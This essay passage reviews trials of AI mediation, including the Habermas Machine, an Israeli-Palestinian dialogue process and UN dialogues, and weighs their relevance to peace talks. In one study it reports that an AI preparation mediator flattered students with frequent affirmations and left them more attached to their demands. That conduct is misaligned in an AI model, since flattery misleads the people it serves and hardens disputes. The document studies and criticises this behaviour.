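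Suppose the real delegations accepted 12 of 200 proposals and the simulated ones accept 70. The developer would make the simulated parties tougher until they also accepted about 6 percent. The timing of acceptances should match too. If the real delegations refused everything for five sessions and then accepted ten proposals in one afternoon, a mediator trained with parties that accept a steady 6 percent wouldn't learn to wait.

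Different archives would help test different behaviour. The disputes that Kwon and colleagues used had no mediator, but the minutes of the chairman's separate meetings in the Brooke–Mayhew talks can show how people respond to one. With the Palestine Papers, a developer could give a model the internal e-mails from before a meeting and see whether it reveals anything the real negotiators withheld. Unpublished notes would be safer for this test because the model is less likely to have seen them in training.

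Small archives will leave some behaviour uncertain. If a delegation walked out of one of 14 recorded sessions, its true walkout rate could be anything from under 1 percent to about a third. Even a simulated party that matches the record perfectly may react wrongly to a new idea. Developers should therefore test a mediator against several versions of each party, from the most flexible to the most stubborn that the records allow, and trust only improvements that appear with every version.

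## Trials of AI mediation with people

Even if simulated parties closely match the historical record, a developer still has to find out whether people will accept a machine's help. The largest trials described here tested the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind built to write statements that a divided group can endorse. The participants were members of the British public discussing politics, which is very different from negotiating an end to a war. But they rated the machine's drafts as they went along, which delegates in the historical negotiations never did.

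### The Habermas Machine

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, report experiments with 5,734 adults in the UK, most of whom came from an online recruitment platform. In groups of about five, they considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16 or privatise the National Health Service. They never spoke to one another. Each wrote privately to the machine, much as delegations in separate rooms talk to a mediator who moves between them. One question took about 15 minutes:

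1. Each participant writes a short opinion, on average 65 words long.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements from these opinions.
3. A second model predicts how each participant would rank the drafts. The system treats the predictions as votes in an election, with equal weight for everyone, and shows participants the leading drafts.
4. Participants rank those drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner.
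5. The system writes and ranks new drafts using the criticisms. Participants rank these too, then choose between the first winner and the revised one.

Both models began as Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model from 2022. The researchers trained the drafting model on statements that earlier participants had rated highly, and the predicting model on those participants' rankings. The reward therefore took minutes to collect. The extra training seems to have helped, because the machine outperformed Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer model that worked from written instructions alone, though current models may need such training less.

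Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators in 75 groups of six, choosing one member of each group at random to mediate. The mediators received instructions and were promised a bonus for each statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 percent of the time. However, the human mediators were amateurs, and neither their statements nor the machine's went through a round of criticism. The machine's statements were also longer (126 words on average against 105), although participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers allowed for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no fairer and no better at including the minority's view. The machine was therefore slightly better than a motivated amateur at writing a summary, but the experiment did not compare it with a professional.

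Criticism from the group improved the drafts. Participants preferred the revised statement to the first one in 64 to 68 percent of cases. They might have preferred it only because they had put effort into it, so the researchers had another 245 people write criticisms and then rank drafts that used them alongside drafts that ignored them. The drafts that used the criticisms still ranked higher.

The groups also became less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured this by the gap between the shares of a group on each side of a question, so in a group of five, a three-to-two split scores 20 points and a four-to-one split scores 60. The average rose by about 8 points, equivalent to about one more person joining the majority for every five groups. In a separate test, 372 people read and rated one another's opinions without the AI mediator, and their groups did not converge. But groups did seem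 to converge in rounds where they preferred the human mediator's statement, so a good statement may have this effect whoever writes it.

A minority could gain weight in the statements while losing supporters to the majority. The researchers used embeddings to estimate how far each statement leaned towards either side. Minorities made up 29 percent of their groups on average, and their opinions had an estimated weight of 29 percent in the first statements and 36 percent in the revised ones. The majority gained supporters in about 30 percent of rounds, and the minority in 20 to 26 percent.

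Finally, 200 people chosen to reflect the UK population took part in three weekly sessions on nine questions. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 percent. Opinion did not change on Brexit, where most people had picked a side years earlier, which is a discouraging sign for conflicts in which people have fought for their side.

### Critics and replies

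The philosopher Henrik Skaug Sætra objects, in BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation*, that people who only write to a machine are not deliberating. Sætra points out that the experiments did not measure whether participants came to trust or respect one another. This matters less in the stages of peace talks when a mediator sees each side separately than in meetings meant to get enemies to speak to each other, such as the one near Oslo between religious leaders from Ethiopia and Eritrea.

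AI can help without removing that contact. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, tested an assistant that suggested how to phrase messages in political arguments. Users could accept, change or ignore its suggestions. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let opponents express their views. Neither changed their position on the policy, so an AI can improve a conversation without bringing the sides closer on the issue.

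In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández (2025) argues that DeepMind's Habermas Machine treats agreement as the necessary result of discussion. Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher it is named after, thought that people must be open to agreement for a discussion to be honest, but he called consensus "unattainable". Palomo Hernández also objects that a language model wrote the questions and the researchers removed any likely to provoke offensive comments, but accepts that a group could choose its own questions. The parties to peace talks would have to do so, because they also negotiate the agenda.

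Participants may also trust the system for the wrong reasons. According to MINT Research's *Letter in Science (2025)*, Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg argue that people may find it objective because they misunderstand design choices such as its method of ranking. For example, someone had to decide that every participant's vote would count equally. If the system gave the most dissatisfied participant more weight, it could choose a different statement from the same opinions. A delegation told only that a computer had found the fairest compromise would not know that the result depended on a design choice it could dispute.

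DeepMind researchers replied to several of these points in January 2026 in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), which reports no new experiment. They argue that common ground can include a clear account of what a group disagrees about, and that people should treat the machine's text as a proposal to criticise or reject. They also suggest showing participants the machine's predictions of their votes and letting them correct those predictions, to make the ranking easier to question. This is a good idea for any AI mediator, since a delegation would quickly notice if the system had the delegation's priorities wrong.

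The essay concedes more about trust, accepting that resolving a conflict may require empathy between the participants and that people may fail to carry out an agreement without it. It calls the use of AI to negotiate a text between states speculative, and suggests that AI might help only in an early phase. It also asks whether people would still take part in good faith if the political stakes were real. None of the 2024 experiments answers that question, because endorsing a statement had no consequences for the participants.

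### Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders

The Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network of civil society groups, ran a process with much higher stakes from April to July 2024, during the war in Gaza. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes how more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders agreed on joint statements. Konya works for Remesh, the company whose software the process used.

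The organisers divided the participants into three groups: Israeli Jews, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and Palestinian citizens of Israel. Each group first held its own dialogue to find out what its members agreed on before meeting the others. The first group had to take part without reassurance from the others, so the organisers started with the Israeli Jews, who belonged to the more powerful side. About 120 people then joined a dialogue among all three groups.

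In a collective dialogue, a moderator asks an open question, and participants answer anonymously and vote on some of one another's answers. Software estimates the votes they don't have time to cast. In this process, the organisers selected answers that had support across the groups, and a GPT-4 model combined them into a few clear statements. Israeli and Palestinian reviewers checked the wording. In the final vote, everyone voted on every statement and the organisers counted only real votes, so errors in the software's estimates could not inflate the published results.

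In the separate dialogues, participants were asked about their red lines, meaning things they would not do themselves or accept from the other side. Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza said they would not accept calls for forced displacement. The Israeli Jews had already said they would not talk of deporting Palestinians. Hearing this gave the Palestinians some reason to trust a joint dialogue.

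One Israeli red line was justifying the attack of 7 October 2023. When a small group of organisers and other Israelis and Palestinians reviewed the results, some worried that this red line would rule out discussing why the attack happened. They agreed to separate justification, which claims that the attack was morally right, from an explanation of its causes. People came up with this distinction in conversation, and it was probably the most skilful piece of mediation in the process. People later used it to discuss other difficult subjects.

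### Max-min agreement

To select statements, the organisers needed a measure that a large group could not dominate. They used max-min agreement, which scores a statement by its support in the group that likes it least. If a(s, G) is the share of group G that agrees with statement s, the score is

a_min(s) = the smallest a(s, G) among all the groups.

The organisers then prefer the statements with the highest scores. In the invented example below, 120 people vote on two statements.

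| Group | Members | Agree with statement 1 | Agree with statement 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israeli Jews | 60 | 95% | 70% |
| Palestinian citizens of Israel | 20 | 90% | 70% |
| Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza | 40 | 30% | 70% |
| All participants | 120 | 72.5% | 70% |
| Max-min agreement | | 30% | 70% |

Statement 1 wins a simple vote because the largest group likes it. Statement 2 wins on max-min agreement. It would still win if another hundred Israeli Jews with the same views joined, so the organisers could accept everyone who wanted to take part without giving the larger side more influence.

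The score becomes less reliable as organisers add groups. If they also divide people by age, sex and religion, some groups will be very small, and one wrongly estimated vote could eliminate a good statement. Konya and colleagues therefore added a second method, which the social media platform X uses to choose notes that correct misleading posts. It predicts each vote as

μ + i_p + i_s + f_p · f_s,

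where μ is the general tendency to agree, i_p is how readily person p agrees with things, and i_s is how widely statement s appeals. The last term is high when the person and the statement lean the same way. If only one side likes a statement, the last term accounts for its support and i_s stays low. A high i_s means that people like the statement whichever way they lean.

The joint dialogue produced five demands to world leaders, each with at least 90 percent agreement in every group, and five messages to people in the region, each with at least 84 percent. Participants ranked an immediate ceasefire and the release of all hostages first. A call to end the occupation and the expansion of settlements had the lowest agreement, at 84 percent.

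But the participants already worked for peace and had volunteered for the process. The most widely supported demand, at 94 percent, was that diplomats include civil society and NGOs in their discussions, as one would expect from people in civil society groups. The organisers also published only part of the results, partly because they feared that someone could use the rest to cause division, so readers can't see how many statements failed or how each side voted. The published record therefore makes agreement look easier than it may have been, as does an archive that keeps only signed agreements.

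There was no control group either, so the same people might have agreed on the same ten statements in an afternoon with a good human facilitator. They might also have agreed on them before they started. Konya and colleagues did not measure agreement beforehand, though they say that many peacebuilders had doubted that a joint dialogue could work.

They also warn that the method favours bland statements, because people agree more easily on something vague. None of the ten published statements sets a border or says who should govern Gaza. A mediator could use them to open a conversation, but would still have to negotiate almost everything a peace agreement needs.

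Konya and colleagues estimate that combining the answers with language models took a few hours, instead of the months that such negotiations over wording can take. In small blind tests, native speakers of Hebrew and Palestinian Arabic preferred statements from a model given instructions and examples in their own language to statements from a model given English ones. A mediation team could run the same small test before relying on a model in another language.

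### The UN's dialogues in Libya and Yemen

The United Nations has used the same kind of dialogue since 2020. Konya and colleagues count more than 60 such dialogues, in countries including Libya, Yemen, Iraq and Haiti. The UN envoy Stephanie Williams used them in Libya during the ceasefire negotiations. The moderator sees answers as they arrive and can ask a new question straight away, so an envoy could find out within an hour why people dislike a proposal.

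Konya and colleagues describe how the UN used these dialogues but not how they affected the negotiations. The Libyan sides signed a ceasefire in October 2020, after foreign intervention had produced a military stalemate, and the elections planned for December 2021 did not take place on time. Neither outcome should be attributed to the dialogues. Yemen's truce of April 2022 is just as hard to attribute, because it followed heavy fighting and Saudi efforts to leave the war.

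Measuring what an envoy learns from a dialogue would be easier. Before seeing the results, the envoy's staff could write down what share of the public they expect to support each proposal. If they expect 60 percent support for a local ceasefire and the dialogue finds 35 percent, they have learned something, and they can record whether they changed the proposal. If their guesses are always close, the envoy doesn't need the dialogue for information, though it may still be useful for showing people that someone is listening.

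### Preparing and calming disputants

Before talks begin, mediators often meet each party alone to find out what it wants and help it prepare. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026) tested whether an AI could do this for students preparing for an imaginary dispute with roommates about chores, guests and quiet hours. Twenty students talked to the AI for about ten minutes, and 18 talked to a professional human mediator.

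The AI had separate parts for talking to the student, guessing the student's priorities, checking each message and writing a report for a human mediator. It had no information about what the roommates wanted. A real mediator could therefore run a separate copy for each delegation without risking that the AI would reveal one side's secrets to the other.

On a five-point scale, students' trust in the mediator rose from 2.80 to 3.47 with the AI and from 3.09 to 3.73 with a person. Their confidence in a good outcome rose by similar amounts. The AI's guesses about what students wanted had 36 percent less error than the human mediators' guesses. Neither kind of mediator made students feel significantly better prepared to understand their roommates.

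The AI's main fault was agreeing with people too much. About 37 percent of its messages contained an affirmation, compared with 19 percent of the human mediators' messages. After talking to it, students rated the disputed issues as slightly more important than before (by 0.20 points on average), whereas those who talked to a person rated them as less important (by 0.36). A delegation that leaves its preparation more attached to every demand will be harder to bring to an agreement.

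Bergen and Kraus then told the AI to affirm less and to challenge vague answers. In a second trial with 22 students, affirmation fell to 17 percent. Trust rose less than in the first trial, and the increase was not statistically significant. The second trial had no human mediators for comparison, and Bergen and Kraus don't report whether the new version made students more flexible, which was the purpose of the change. The students did not go on to negotiate in either trial.

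In Hale and Gratch's experiment, people playing sellers negotiated a dispute with a simulated customer over a basketball shirt. Each dispute had an AI mediator, an untrained human mediator or no mediator. Sellers expressed less negative emotion just after the AI mediator spoke. Their negative emotion did not drop significantly after human mediators spoke, or at the points in unmediated disputes where the AI would have stepped in. The AI suggested a trade at 38 percent of its opportunities, compared with 7 percent for the human mediators.

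Calmer sellers did not clearly settle more often. Talks failed most often with a human mediator (58 percent), but the differences between the three groups (human mediator, AI mediator and no mediator) could be due to chance. Researchers would need about 800 disputes in each group to reliably detect the 7-point gap between the AI mediator and no mediator. Both kinds of mediator could also see how many points each side had assigned to each issue, information that few armed groups would give a mediator and fewer would give honestly.

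### What trials can record

These experiments are much less realistic than notes from peace talks, but they contain information that a developer can't recover from old notes.

| Trial | Participants | Compared with | What participants reported | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habermas Machine | 5,734 UK adults in all | Amateur mediators, and reading others' opinions | Agreement with each draft, and its quality | Behaviour when the stakes are real |
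| Israeli-Palestinian process | About 120 in the joint dialogue | Nothing | Agreement with each statement, and their order of importance | How much the process changed |
| Preparation for a roommate dispute | 60 students | Professional mediators, in the first trial only | Trust, confidence, importance of each issue | Whether they would negotiate better |
| Dispute over a shirt | 164 people playing sellers | Amateur mediators, and no mediator | How much each issue mattered to them | Disputes between two people |

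Comparison groups are the most valuable thing these trials add to the historical record. Tessler and colleagues had 372 people only read one another's opinions, which let them rule out that reading alone brought the groups together. Historians have no such group to show what would have happened at Camp David without Carter.

Ratings by the parties also show how close a rejected draft came to being accepted. An archive may record that a delegation refused a text, but not whether it objected to the whole text or only one word. Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments rated several drafts of the same statement and explained what was wrong with the winning one, which gives a model much more to learn from than a record of whether the parties signed. DeepMind has published the data, so other researchers can train on it and check the results.

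Developers could take an unresolved question from an archive, such as who should police a contested port, and ask people from the affected communities to rate several possible clauses and explain their objections. This would pair a realistic problem with the ratings that the archive lacks. The answers would show what ordinary people think of a clause today, which may differ from what a delegation would have accepted at the time.

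It is also easier to obtain consent before an experiment than decades after a negotiation. Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments knew that an algorithm wrote the statements. In the other trials, Hale and Gratch told sellers only afterwards that the customer was an AI, and Bergen and Kraus instructed their AI not to say it was an AI when it introduced itself, though it had to answer honestly if asked. Neither practice would be acceptable in peace talks, because a delegation might leave if it discovered it had been confiding in a machine.

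Telling people that AI is involved may also affect who takes part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a discussion if AI would facilitate it, especially those already sceptical of AI. Trials that rely on volunteers may therefore overstate how well delegates who had no say in the choice would accept an AI mediator.

### From volunteers to armed parties

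Unlike volunteers in an experiment, delegates to peace talks have to answer to leaders, fighters and voters, who may reject what they agreed. In October 2016 Colombians voted down the peace agreement between their government and the FARC, with 50.2 percent against, and the two sides had to revise it. If an AI mediator had been trained on the delegates' ratings, the rejected version would have counted as a success.

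Collective dialogues could reduce this problem by showing negotiators, before they sign, which terms their supporters oppose. These dialogues would work less well for an armed group whose members can't safely say what they think, even anonymously.

People with something to gain also have a reason to misstate their views. Suppose two sides are dividing ten ministries, and an AI always proposes the midpoint between their demands. If the rebels ask for six and the government offers two, it proposes four. If the rebels ask for ten instead, it proposes six. The Habermas Machine is harder to manipulate than this, because it uses rankings and people vote on the results, but it still relies on people writing what they believe. In their 2026 essay, Tessler and colleagues call for tests in which participants try to exploit the system. Experienced negotiators would be good participants for such tests.

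Some groups want the talks to fail and try to wreck any agreement, often by violence. Mediators call these groups spoilers. After the first Oslo agreement of 1993, an Israeli extremist killed 29 Muslim worshippers in Hebron, Hamas bombed Israeli buses, and another Israeli extremist assassinated the prime minister, Yitzhak Rabin. The attackers did not need wide support to badly damage the peace process.

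Max-min agreement scores each proposal by its support in the least supportive group, so it has no good way to deal with armed groups that reject every serious proposal. If organisers include a group that gives every serious proposal 5 percent support, none can score above 5 percent, and the ranking depends on the people who least want a settlement. If they leave the group out, scores rise, but the group is still armed and has not agreed to anything. The organisers therefore have to decide who counts as a party, which is one of the most political decisions in any peace process.

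Enforcement is a further difficulty. A rebel group that gives up its weapons can't easily take them back if the government breaks its word. Let p be the chance that the government keeps its promise, G what the rebels gain if it does, and L what they lose if it attacks them after they disarm. They should disarm only if

pG > (1 − p)L.

Nobody in the trials had to rely on another participant's promise, as rebels must when they make peace with a government. If the rebels would lose nine times as much from a broken agreement as they would gain from a kept one, they need to be more than 90 percent sure that the government will keep its word. The FARC had good reason for doubt, because gunmen murdered thousands of members of the Patriotic Union, a party it had helped to found during peace talks in the 1980s. A well-written clause can set up monitoring, but the rebels' confidence depends on whether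 the monitors arrive and whether anyone will act on their reports.

The results are therefore most likely to carry over to tasks that require little trust in the machine or between the parties, such as summarising each side's position, combining public comments and preparing a delegation for a meeting. Even for these tasks, the evidence comes mainly from students and online volunteers, so a mediation team should run its own trial.

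A mediation team could start with the summaries it sends to delegations after meetings. If the delegates agree, the team could toss a coin to choose whether staff write each summary themselves or correct a draft by an AI running on the team's own computers. The delegates would then rate its accuracy from 1 to 5 without knowing which method staff used. If ratings typically vary by about one point, 30 summaries of each kind would be enough to detect an average difference of about 0.7 points. The team would need more summaries if the same few delegates rated all of them. It should also count the errors that staff correct in each AI draft before anyone outside the team sees it.
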